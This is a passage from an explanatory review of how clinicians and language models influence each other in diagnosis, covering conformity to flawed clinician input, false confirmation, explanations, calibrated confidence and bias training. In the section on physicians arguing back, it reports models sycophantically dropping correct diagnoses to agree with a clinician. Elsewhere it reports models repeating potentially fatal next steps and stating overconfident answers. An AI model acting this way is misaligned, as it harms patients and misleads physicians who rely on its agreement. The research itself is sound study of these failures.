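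The gap in diagnoses is too large to be due to chance, but the sample covered only two of the six vignettes, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged which diagnoses matched. The analysis also measured agreement rather than accuracy. GPT-4 offered five diagnoses, so it could repeat all three of the physician's and still add the correct one that the physician had missed.

### The same physicians' answers, with and without exposure

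In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) took 92 sets of answers that 28 physicians had written in the trial. They gave GPT-4o the same cases 20 times with each set and 20 times without it. GPT-4o's list shared at least three diagnoses with the physician's in 79% of runs that included those answers and 8% of runs that didn't.

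This time the researchers also measured accuracy. In 25 of the 92 sets, the physician had left out both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it, so these physicians most needed the model to correct them. For these sets, GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis in 482 of 500 runs (96%) when it had only the case, but in 306 of 500 (61%) when it also had the physician's answers.

One vignette accounts for 158 of the 176 lost diagnoses. On that case, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 90% to 2%, while on three others it stayed at 100%. The average is therefore a poor guide to the effect on a new case, but the effect can be severe.

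Part of the AI-first group's 8.9-point lead on final diagnoses and next steps could therefore have come from the other group pasting its list into the model, rather than from writing the list.

### How much models differ

For their main study, Lopez and colleagues used 61 case records from the New England Journal of Medicine and eight models, which they tested in 21 configurations. The configurations varied how much some of the models reasoned before answering. Each model diagnosed every case 20 times under three conditions:

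- **Case alone:** the model received only the patient's details.
- **Good clinician input:** it also received a differential that included the correct diagnosis, with suitable next steps.
- **Flawed clinician input:** it received the same differential without the correct diagnosis, and with next steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest.

Although the model was instructed to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician, flawed input made it an average of 5.4 percentage points less likely to list the correct diagnosis. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations.

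| Model | Change with flawed input, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| Qwen3 80B, without reasoning | −11.7 |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | −3.9 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | −10.4 |
| GPT-5, higher reasoning settings | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all settings | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, both settings | −0.7 to +0.2 |

More reasoning made GPT-5 and Qwen3 less susceptible to the clinician's answer, but it made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o, the most susceptible model, is also the oldest of the eight and closely related to the one used in the trial. The trial may therefore exaggerate the problem for physicians who use newer models.

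Models also repeated clinicians' flawed next steps. Physicians had graded 246 of these steps by how much harm they could cause. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of its 20 runs, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. Because models often repeated a harmful step in only a few runs, Lopez and colleagues tried keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half. The average share of potentially fatal steps repeated in the output fell from 32% to 5%, and the filter kept 73% of the helpful steps that clinicians had suggested.

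These cases are harder than most that physicians see, and the researchers wrote the flawed input themselves. No physician read the models' replies, so the study doesn't show how many of these errors would have reached a patient.

### When the physician argues back

Lopez and colleagues also tested what happened when a clinician disputed the model's diagnosis. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis when the model was wrong, and for a plausible alternative when it was right.

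| Model | Switched to the right diagnosis | Abandoned the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26% to 28% | 6% to 7% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

When GPT-4o and the clinician disagreed, GPT-4o almost always switched to the clinician's diagnosis, so its agreement was no evidence that the clinician was right. This is an extreme form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user's stated view. Reasoning made GPT-5 much less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis when the clinician disagreed, but also much less likely to accept a correction when its own diagnosis was wrong.

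A physician can recognise when a model changes its answer to agree with them after an argument. The influence of a pasted list of diagnoses is harder to spot, because the model's output can include those diagnoses as if they came from an independent analysis.

### Telling the model that the physician is unsure

An easy remedy is to add a sentence saying that the clinician is not confident in their reasoning. The researchers tried this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude listed the correct diagnosis in 70.5% of runs with the case alone, 67.3% with flawed input, and 73.0% with flawed input and the added sentence. The sentence also eliminated the drop caused by flawed input for the other two models, and all three kept the benefit of good input.

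It improved the ranking of diagnoses less. With flawed input, GPT-5 and Gemini ranked the correct diagnosis first little or no more often than before. GPT-5 also still repeated dangerous next steps. It repeated 41% of the potentially fatal ones at least once without any added wording, and between 37% and 52% with the different wordings tested.

A physician who is confidently wrong won't tell the model that they are unsure. Software could add that statement to every query, which seems reasonable because it did no measurable harm when the clinician was right.

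### False confirmation

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, use the term "false confirmation" for an AI wrongly validating a clinician's mistake. False confirmation undermines the obvious safety rule of asking a colleague whenever the AI disagrees, because there is no disagreement when the physician and the AI make the same mistake. Some ethicists therefore want a second human opinion even when the AI agrees, though that would remove much of the time saved by using the AI.

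The most direct experiment comes from pathology. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) appears to analyse the same data as *Stuck on Suggestions*, in which 28 experts made tumour-cell estimates for 20 images, first without the AI's advice and then with it two weeks later. The analysis includes only cases in which the expert was wrong by more than 5 percentage points both times, and compares two situations.

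| | AI close to the expert's first estimate, and wrong in the same direction | AI more than 15 points from the expert's first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 78 | 139 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate in the final answer | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight of the expert's own first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Experts seemed to rely more on the AI when it agreed with their mistaken answer, and they were more confident in the result. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI's agreement caused confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief.

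The difference in weights is weaker evidence than it looks, because of how the researchers selected the cases. In the right-hand column, the AI was sometimes accurate. Experts who followed it in those cases got the right answer and dropped out of the sample, which left the experts who had ignored it. In the left-hand column, the AI was always wrong, so the experts who followed it stayed in. That alone would make the AI's weight look larger on the left. The two estimates on the left are also so close that it is hard to tell which one an expert was following. The difference in confidence is more persuasive, although the images on which expert and AI agreed may have looked easier.

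Other evidence suggests that physicians rarely reconsider once an AI agrees with them. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study of recurring ear infections in which almost no physician revised a wrong judgement that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions* (Rosenbacke, 2026), a bachelor's thesis that analyses 4,905 decisions by dermatologists, likewise reports that even the most accurate dermatologists did not reliably notice when they and the AI were both wrong.

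In the pathology experiment, the AI never received the expert's estimate, so any shared mistake was a coincidence. Physicians who paste their differential into a chatbot can lead it to repeat their mistake. In the rerun of the GPT-4 trial, physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 27% of their answers. If GPT-4o had worked from the case alone, its list and the physician's would both have omitted the correct diagnosis about 1% of the time. With the physician's answers in the prompt, both lists omitted it about 10.5% of the time.

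Rosenbacke and colleagues advise physicians to make their decision before consulting AI. Doing so gives little protection against false confirmation if the physician then types the decision into the prompt.

### When the clinician's list improves the answer

Clinicians' lists can also improve a model's answer. In the main study by Lopez and colleagues, good input raised the rate at which models listed the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, with significant gains in all 21 configurations. The gains ranged from 9.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 44.2 for Qwen3 without reasoning. If these averages held in practice, sharing a differential would improve the model's list overall as long as the physician's list was right more than about 21% of the time.

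That calculation makes the practice look better than it is, because the model's list improves when the physician already has the correct diagnosis and gets worse when they don't. Much of the improvement may also come from the model copying the correct diagnosis from the physician's list.

Copying may not fully explain the improvement. All 21 configurations also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often, which required picking it out from the clinician's alternatives. This would help a physician who has the right condition on their list but can't decide between it and two others. However, the researchers don't say where the correct diagnosis stood on the clinician's list, so its position may have helped the models.

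A physician may also know something that the model doesn't, such as how ill the patient looks. They can tell the model this as a finding, without naming the diagnosis it suggests.

### Keeping the two opinions separate

The simplest way to keep both opinions independent is for the physician to record a differential where the model can't access it and give the model only the case. The physician compares the two lists once both are final. Lopez and colleagues recommend a similar "model-first" workflow for models that conform easily, in which the model produces its differential before anyone enters a clinician's reasoning. A physician can follow this workflow and still finish their own list before reading the model's.

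The physician can still get a critique by sharing their list in a follow-up message. Lopez and colleagues warn that the model may be swayed whenever its reasoning is combined with the physician's, so the software should keep the model's original list on the screen. If the critique drops a diagnosis from that list, the physician can ask why.

The case description can also reveal the physician's opinion. Some physicians in Siden and colleagues' study summarised the case in their own words. A summary that mentions "probable pneumonia", or omits a swollen leg that doesn't fit that diagnosis, passes on the physician's first impression even without a differential. Pasting in the original history, examination and test results avoids some of this, although a physician who suspected pneumonia from the start may never have looked at the leg.

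## Whether explanations and stated confidence help clinicians catch errors

Physicians have to decide whether to believe a model's answer even if they have already written their own. An explanation might help by giving them steps to check, and a confidence figure might help by showing which answers most need checking. If either worked well enough, it could protect physicians from wrong suggestions regardless of when they consulted the model.

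### Reasons, lists and bare diagnoses

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested different formats on 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, making 2,020 assessments in all. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without a model or to see one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

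- **Diagnosis only:** a single diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- **Differential list:** five diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification.
- **Step-by-step reasoning:** a single diagnosis and the steps that led to it.

| Output | Radiologists | GPT-4 alone correct | Radiologists' gain over no model, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
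| Differential list | 30 | 65% first, 80% anywhere on the list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list of diagnoses (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct a model's errors. They also report how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, or as the first item on its list, but those figures give little support for that explanation.

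| Output | GPT-4's diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 90% | 81% | 25% | 31% |
| Differential list | 88% | 75% | 63% | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91% | 94% | No such cases | 30% |

When GPT-4 was right, radiologists who agreed with it were also right, so the first two columns also give the radiologists' accuracy. When it was wrong, their accuracy was at most the rate at which they disagreed with it: 70% with reasoning, 69% to 75% with only a diagnosis, and 20% to 37% with a list. The true figures are lower, because a radiologist can reject one wrong diagnosis and give another. In the reasoning group, accuracy on these cases can't have been much above 37%, since GPT-4 alone was right 80% of the time and outperformed every group.

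Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning therefore repeated its mistakes about as often as those who saw only its diagnosis. They did better overall mainly because they used its correct answers more often. GPT-4 also gave them more correct answers, since it solved one more of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step. If radiologists are right about 90% of the time with correct advice and 35% with wrong advice, that one case accounts for nearly 3 points of the 7.2-point difference.

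The second column is also some evidence against the idea that radiologists were checking the steps. They accepted a correct diagnosis 94% of the time when the reasoning behind it was flawed, and 91% when it was sound. They may simply have recognised the right diagnosis, but in that case the reasoning didn't help them.

Two further analyses gave different results on whether the format of GPT-4's output had an effect apart from its accuracy. When the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists who saw reasoning had about 1.7 times the odds of a correct answer as those who saw only a diagnosis. But when the researchers included only cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the differences were not significant. Accuracy was 94% with reasoning, 96% with a list and 90% with only a diagnosis. Those percentages are consistent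 with a set of only eight cases, so this analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

### Why the list of alternatives did worst

Radiologists who saw a differential list repeated GPT-4's mistakes most often, even though a list ought to discourage physicians from settling on one diagnosis too early. The ranking was part of the problem, because radiologists seem to have treated the first item as the model's answer, and that item was wrong more often than the single diagnosis the other groups saw. GPT-4 put the correct diagnosis first in 13 of the 20 cases and second in three, and left it out in four.

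That doesn't explain why radiologists found the list's mistakes so much harder to reject. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness. They cite a 1978 study by Fischhoff and colleagues of fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. These diagrams can make people overlook causes that aren't shown.

Spitzer and colleagues print one case in full that shows how this could happen. A 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket, and signs of cancer in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. She had a melanoma of the eye, which GPT-4's list omitted but both of the other outputs mentioned. The list contained metastatic carcinoma, three other conditions of the eye socket and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, with reasons why the last four fitted less well than the first. A radiologist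 could check and agree with all of those reasons and still miss the melanoma.

The kinds of mistakes may also have differed. GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format, and "metastatic carcinoma" is close enough to the correct diagnosis that a radiologist could easily accept it. The British general practitioners who benefited from early lists had much better lists, which always included the correct diagnosis at a random position.

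### Image explanations and a biased model

Earlier research gave more reason to doubt that explanations expose errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays.

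Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, a difference of 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common at that age. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, work out that the model was using it to estimate age, and conclude that the prediction was worthless. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants didn't know that AI could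 be systematically biased against some groups of patients.

Heat maps have also added little benefit when shown with accurate predictions. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The further gain with the heat map could be due to chance.

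### When an explanation exposes an error

An explanation can expose an error if it contains a false claim that the clinician can check against the case. For example, a clinician can check the claim "The scan shows a mass in the right lung" by looking at the scan. A heat map contains no such claim, because it shows where the model found something but not what it found or why that matters.

A clinician can check a written explanation even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Errors are harder to catch when every statement is true but the model has left something out, as with the melanoma. Checking the steps won't reveal the omission, so the clinician has to think of the missing finding or diagnosis. This is one reason to write a differential even when the model explains its answer. If a diagnosis appears only on the physician's list, the physician can ask why the model left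 it out.

Citations can persuade physicians in the same way. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians also judged whether the guideline and textbook passages that the model cited supported its answer, and these judgements were strongly related to what they did next.

| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support the answer | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
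| Model right, physician wrong at first: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Model wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians had already answered, and 15 of the 17 harmful switches happened when they thought a passage supported the wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues point out that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and physicians often didn't notice that the fact was missing.

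Physicians still had good reason to give weight to the citations, because the model was right on 93% of questions when most raters thought a passage supported its answer, and on 66% when they didn't. The numbers of harmful switches are also small. And physicians rated the passages after seeing the answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because the answer had already persuaded them. An experiment that randomly paired right and wrong answers with good and bad citations would show whether the citations themselves persuade physicians.

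Detailed reasons can do similar harm. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, written reasons made lay people follow more wrong predictions.

### What a confidence figure must satisfy

A confidence figure could help even when an explanation doesn't, because physicians could use it to decide which answers to check without having to spot an error first. To be useful, the figure must be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. For example, of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct.

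Calibration alone is not enough for stated confidence to help clinicians catch errors. The hypothetical models below each answer 100 cases and get 75 right. In this example, a physician rechecks only the answers with stated confidence below 80%.

| Model | Stated confidence | Correct answers | Answers to recheck | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% on 60 cases, 45% on 40 | 57 and 18 | 40 | 22 of 25 |
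| B | 75% on all 100 | 75 | 100 | 25 of 25 |
| C | 95% on all 100 | 75 | 0 | 0 of 25 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only A helps the physician decide which answers to recheck. Model C is overconfident by 20 points, and its stated confidence would discourage the physician from checking anything.

Researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is zero for A and B and 20 points for C. This measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, although overconfidence is much more dangerous here.

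A calibrated figure could also help a physician settle a disagreement. In the earlier example of a 75% accurate physician and a 90% accurate model with independent errors, when only one of them was right, it was the model three times out of four. If the model is only 60% confident, that share falls to a third:

**(0.60 × 0.25) ÷ (0.60 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.75) = 33%**

When they disagree, the physician should switch to the model's answer if its stated confidence is higher than their own chance of being right, and otherwise keep their answer. If the model's stated confidence is 90% but it is right only 70% of the time, this rule leads the physician to switch even though the model is right in only 44% of such disagreements.

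### How well current models meet that standard

Models' stated confidence matches their accuracy fairly well on exam questions. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026, *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*) asked six models how confident they were in their answers to 2,000 medical questions. The expected calibration error was about 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, 9 for Gemini 2.5 and 13 for GPT-4o. Gemini was more accurate than Claude but less well calibrated, so accuracy is a poor guide to how far to trust a model's stated confidence. Averaged across models, the error ranged from 4 points for skin questions to 14 for social and preventive medicine.

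A model can be well calibrated on exam questions and still be overconfident in diagnosis. In October 2026, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues tested models on exam questions and on 52 difficult cases, each with a list of up to 18 possible diagnoses (*Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, 2026). Jev, a model that chooses between fixed options and gives each a probability, was almost perfectly calibrated on the exam questions. On the cases, its confidence averaged 66%, but it was right 50% of the time.

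GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, did much better. It was right on 77% of the cases, with an average stated confidence of 81%. All 23 answers with at least 90% confidence were correct, compared with 17 of the other 29. A physician who rechecked only those 29 would have reviewed all 12 of the model's errors. But 23 answers is a small sample, so the true error rate at that confidence level could plausibly be as high as 14%.

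This encouraging result depends on the correct diagnosis being on the list. In another 18 cases it was missing, and GPT-6 Sol never chose "None of the above" when the researchers added that option. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, found a similar problem with GPT-5 on 500 exam questions. Its average confidence of 81% closely matched its accuracy of 83%. When they replaced the correct answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time, and its average confidence fell only to 69%. The test is slightly unfair because the questions still contained enough information to determine the answer, and only the right option was missing. But a physician who asks a model to choose from their own list of diagnoses could create the same situation.

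Models also have trouble with incomplete or conflicting findings. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatric benchmark, found that the most accurate models still often committed to a diagnosis when important information was missing. Changing the prompt made them withhold a diagnosis too often instead. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was generally underconfident, but when signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression conflicted, it was right in only four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Nine trials is a very small sample, but physicians are most likely to want help when findings conflict.

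A differential needs a believable probability for each diagnosis, which is harder for models to provide. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) asked models to divide 100% among four diagnoses and found that several models gave substantial probability to clinically unacceptable ones.

### What clinicians do with stated confidence

Even a well-calibrated confidence score helps only if clinicians respond to it sensibly. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), 28 healthcare professionals made breast cancer decisions with an AI that displayed a confidence score. High scores increased their trust but led them to rely on the AI too much, which lowered their accuracy. Low scores made them agree with the AI less and take longer to decide.

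Confidence scores are meant to make clinicians take more care over low-confidence advice. They are dangerous when wrong answers get high scores, which would happen less often with a better-calibrated system. The study was small and compared performance before and after changes in the display, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

Without a reliable confidence figure, physicians have to judge for themselves when to trust the advice. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a Japanese study, asked ten physicians to make this judgment for 20 cases each. They judged correctly in 123 of 200 cases, and their diagnoses were right in 54.5% of those, compared with 20.8% of the rest. But asking physicians whether they trust the advice doesn't give them the information they need to decide, and their overall accuracy of 41.5%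 was no better than the 46% of ten physicians who weren't asked.

A model can also express uncertainty in words. Boie and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced users' overreliance on a language model. Those users were not clinicians, however, and such phrases are useful only if they appear only with doubtful answers. A model that hedges every answer is like model B in the example, because the physician can't tell from the hedges which answers to check.

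*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives two points out of five for a generic "please consult a doctor". For full marks, a model must separate established conclusions from probable, possible and unresolved ones, explain why a conclusion is uncertain and, where relevant, suggest a step that would reduce the uncertainty. A physician can act on that kind of explanation, for instance by ordering the test that would distinguish two diagnoses.

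### Labels and impressions

Telling clinicians where advice comes from has affected their opinions of it more than their decisions, as in the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues.

An experiment on diagnosing strep throat by telehealth found a similar split. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that clinicians gave an average trust rating of 4.95 to the Centor score, a familiar checklist, and about 4.6 to two versions of an AI tool. Yet higher agreement with the AI went with lower trust. The experiment's report, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, notes that the advice was always correct, so the experiment can't show whether lower trust would have helped clinicians reject mistakes. A warning label that makes physicians more sceptical in a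 survey may therefore not improve their accuracy.

Physicians are also poor judges of which explanations help them. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, although those who saw a list repeated at least twice as many of GPT-4's mistakes. In *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024), 220 physicians read chest X-rays with an AI that either highlighted an area of the image or showed similar images from earlier patients. The type of explanation affected their accuracy and trust, even when they were unaware of it. A hospital that chooses a format based on physicians' preferences could easily pick one that makes errors harder to catch. It would learn more by testing each format on cases that the model gets wrong.

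## Whether training helps clinicians resist wrong suggestions

If physicians could learn to spot wrong suggestions, a hospital wouldn't need a rule about when to consult the model. They could read its answer first, use it when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. The training would also help with any chatbot, whereas a screen that requires physicians to enter their own differential first works only in the software that includes it.

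Most of the evidence comes from research on diagnostic error that predates medical chatbots. Educators have warned physicians about common biases, had them list the findings for and against each diagnosis, and taught them to tell similar diseases apart.

### Warnings about bias

Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, listed 32 biases that could affect a diagnosis. He proposed teaching medical students to recognise situations where a bias is likely and to counter it deliberately.

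*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) tested this kind of teaching on 191 final-year students at McMaster University in Canada. At the start of a four-week emergency medicine placement, 145 students attended a 90-minute seminar on two biases, with practice cases and feedback, while the other 46 used the time for private study. The first bias was availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. The second was ending the search after finding one diagnosis, which can leave another unnoticed.

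More than three weeks later, the students diagnosed six cases in an exam. Two cases had a second diagnosis to find, such as a dislocated fingertip joint in addition to a broken bone in the hand. Another two had only one diagnosis. In the last two, the correct diagnosis was uncommon and easy to mistake for a common one.

| | Seminar | Private study |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
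| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Students in both groups often kept looking after the first diagnosis, but many then saw a second abnormality that wasn't there. They needed to get better at reading X-rays and heart tracings, which a warning about stopping too early doesn't teach.

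The trial was not randomised. The first eight groups of students took the seminar and the next three did not. A curriculum change left the control group small. The researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference, so they could easily have missed one of 10 points.

*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a reminder given during diagnosis, rather than a seminar weeks earlier, and found no significant improvement in accuracy. Some doctors and students got an on-screen checklist called SLOW, which prompted them after each case to ask whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. They solved an average of 2.8 cases out of ten, and people without the checklist solved 3.1 (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.94 to 0.45). This is weak evidence, because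 only 76 of the 300 people who joined gave usable answers. The checklist also didn't significantly slow people down, and the researchers wonder whether some just clicked through it. In separate interviews, doctors said they thought it made them more accurate.

Some training about bias has worked. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors and ways to avoid them made fewer mistakes on written cases designed to provoke those errors. The trial covered only the diagnosis of bipolar disorder in children, so participants may also have learned something about the disease. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences*, a 2026 teaching guide, cites a study in which final-year students who had been taught about biases did better than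 a control group on five cases that contained common ones, but the study was only quasi-experimental.

### Deliberate reflection

Deliberate reflection makes physicians test a diagnosis against the facts of the case. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, describe the usual steps:

1. Write down the first diagnosis that comes to mind, then reread the case.
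2. List the findings that support it and those that count against it.
3. Write down alternative diagnoses.
4. List the findings for and against each alternative.
5. Rank all the diagnoses and choose one.

Some versions also ask for findings that should be present if the diagnosis were correct but are missing from the case.

In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Sílvia Mamede and colleagues tested reflection on 36 internal medicine residents in Rotterdam. The residents first evaluated the diagnoses given for six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had different diagnoses. They then diagnosed those four again using reflection.

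The 18 second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alike cases and 2.19 on the others, as they would if the earlier cases had misled them. After they reflected, their look-alike score rose to 2.03, closing about three-quarters of the gap. But the 18 first-year residents scored higher on the look-alikes (2.03) than on the others (1.42), and their look-alike score rose to 2.31 after reflection. Every resident reflected during a second look at the case, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look alone.

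Later results have been mixed. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* used Mamede's method with 117 residents but did not produce the bias. The review *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which reflection did not always correct residents' mistakes on dengue fever cases.

Lambe and colleagues found no benefit from reflection among 186 medical students, who each diagnosed four cases. One group gave only a first impression. The other two groups reflected and had to list either two or six alternative diagnoses.

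| | First impression only | Two alternatives | Six alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impression correct | 47% | 49% | 45% |
| Final diagnosis correct | 47% | 42% | 41% |
| Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list | 47% | 70% | 72% |

When students changed their diagnosis after reflecting, they corrected an error in 30 cases and introduced one in 40. In nearly 30% of cases, they had listed the correct diagnosis but chose another. Writing a differential helped these students think of the right condition, but they lacked the knowledge to choose it. They might have been just as unsure which diagnosis to choose from a model's list.

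Across many studies, reflection and similar tools improve diagnosis a little. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) reviewed 44 studies of several kinds of training and estimated that guided reflection improved diagnosis by 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies of reasoning tools that clinicians could use at work and found a smaller gain of 0.20 standard deviations (0.10 to 0.29), after leaving out three studies in which participants had first trained with the tool. If scores vary as much as they did among Lambe's students, these effects would be gains of about 10 and 5 percentage points.

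These averages come mostly from tests of general accuracy, which may not reflect how well clinicians resist a wrong suggestion. The closest evidence is a study of 79 third-year residents, summarised in *From Classroom to Clinic*, a review of orthopaedic education. Each case came with a referral diagnosis. According to the review, residents accepted 25.9% of misleading referral diagnoses without reflection and 17.6% with it, and reflection raised their accuracy when the referral diagnosis was right from 49.1% to 62.0%. Physicians consulting a model likewise need to make fewer harmful switches without giving up helpful ones. Repeating the study with a model's suggestions would be worthwhile, because they come with longer and more persuasive arguments than a referral letter.

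Reflection takes time, however, and Lambe and colleagues allowed up to 15 minutes per case. Steven Pauker and John Wong of Tufts Medical Center wrote in an editorial on the 2010 experiment that reflection "must be applied selectively to be practical", and that nobody had shown how to recognise when it was needed (quoted in Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors*, 2010). Physicians are not very good at recognising this. When Sandra Monteiro and colleagues let residents choose which of their diagnoses to review, the residents tended to pick the doubtful ones but changed few of their wrong answers.

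### Knowledge of look-alike diseases

In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) taught 91 second-year residents from eight Brazilian teaching hospitals about diseases they might confuse, without mentioning bias. Each resident spent two hours on cases of either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. For each case, residents compared the possible diagnoses and identified the "discriminating features" that point to one disease rather than its look-alikes. They then checked their work against tables that four experts had completed.

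A week later, in what seemed to be a separate study, each resident read a case labelled either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. They then diagnosed six new cases, three resembling inflammatory bowel disease and three resembling hepatitis, but all six had other diagnoses. Each resident had already studied only one of these two groups of look-alikes.

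| Average score (0 to 1) | Had just read about a similar-looking disease | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Had studied this group of diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Had not studied it | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Among residents who had just read about a similar-looking disease, those who had studied the group scored 0.16 higher than those who had not (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27). They gave the disease they had just read about as their answer in 10% of cases, compared with 20% for the others. Studying made little difference when residents had not just read about a similar disease. The exercise therefore seems to have helped residents resist a misleading idea, which is closer to resisting a wrong suggestion than a general rise in accuracy would be.

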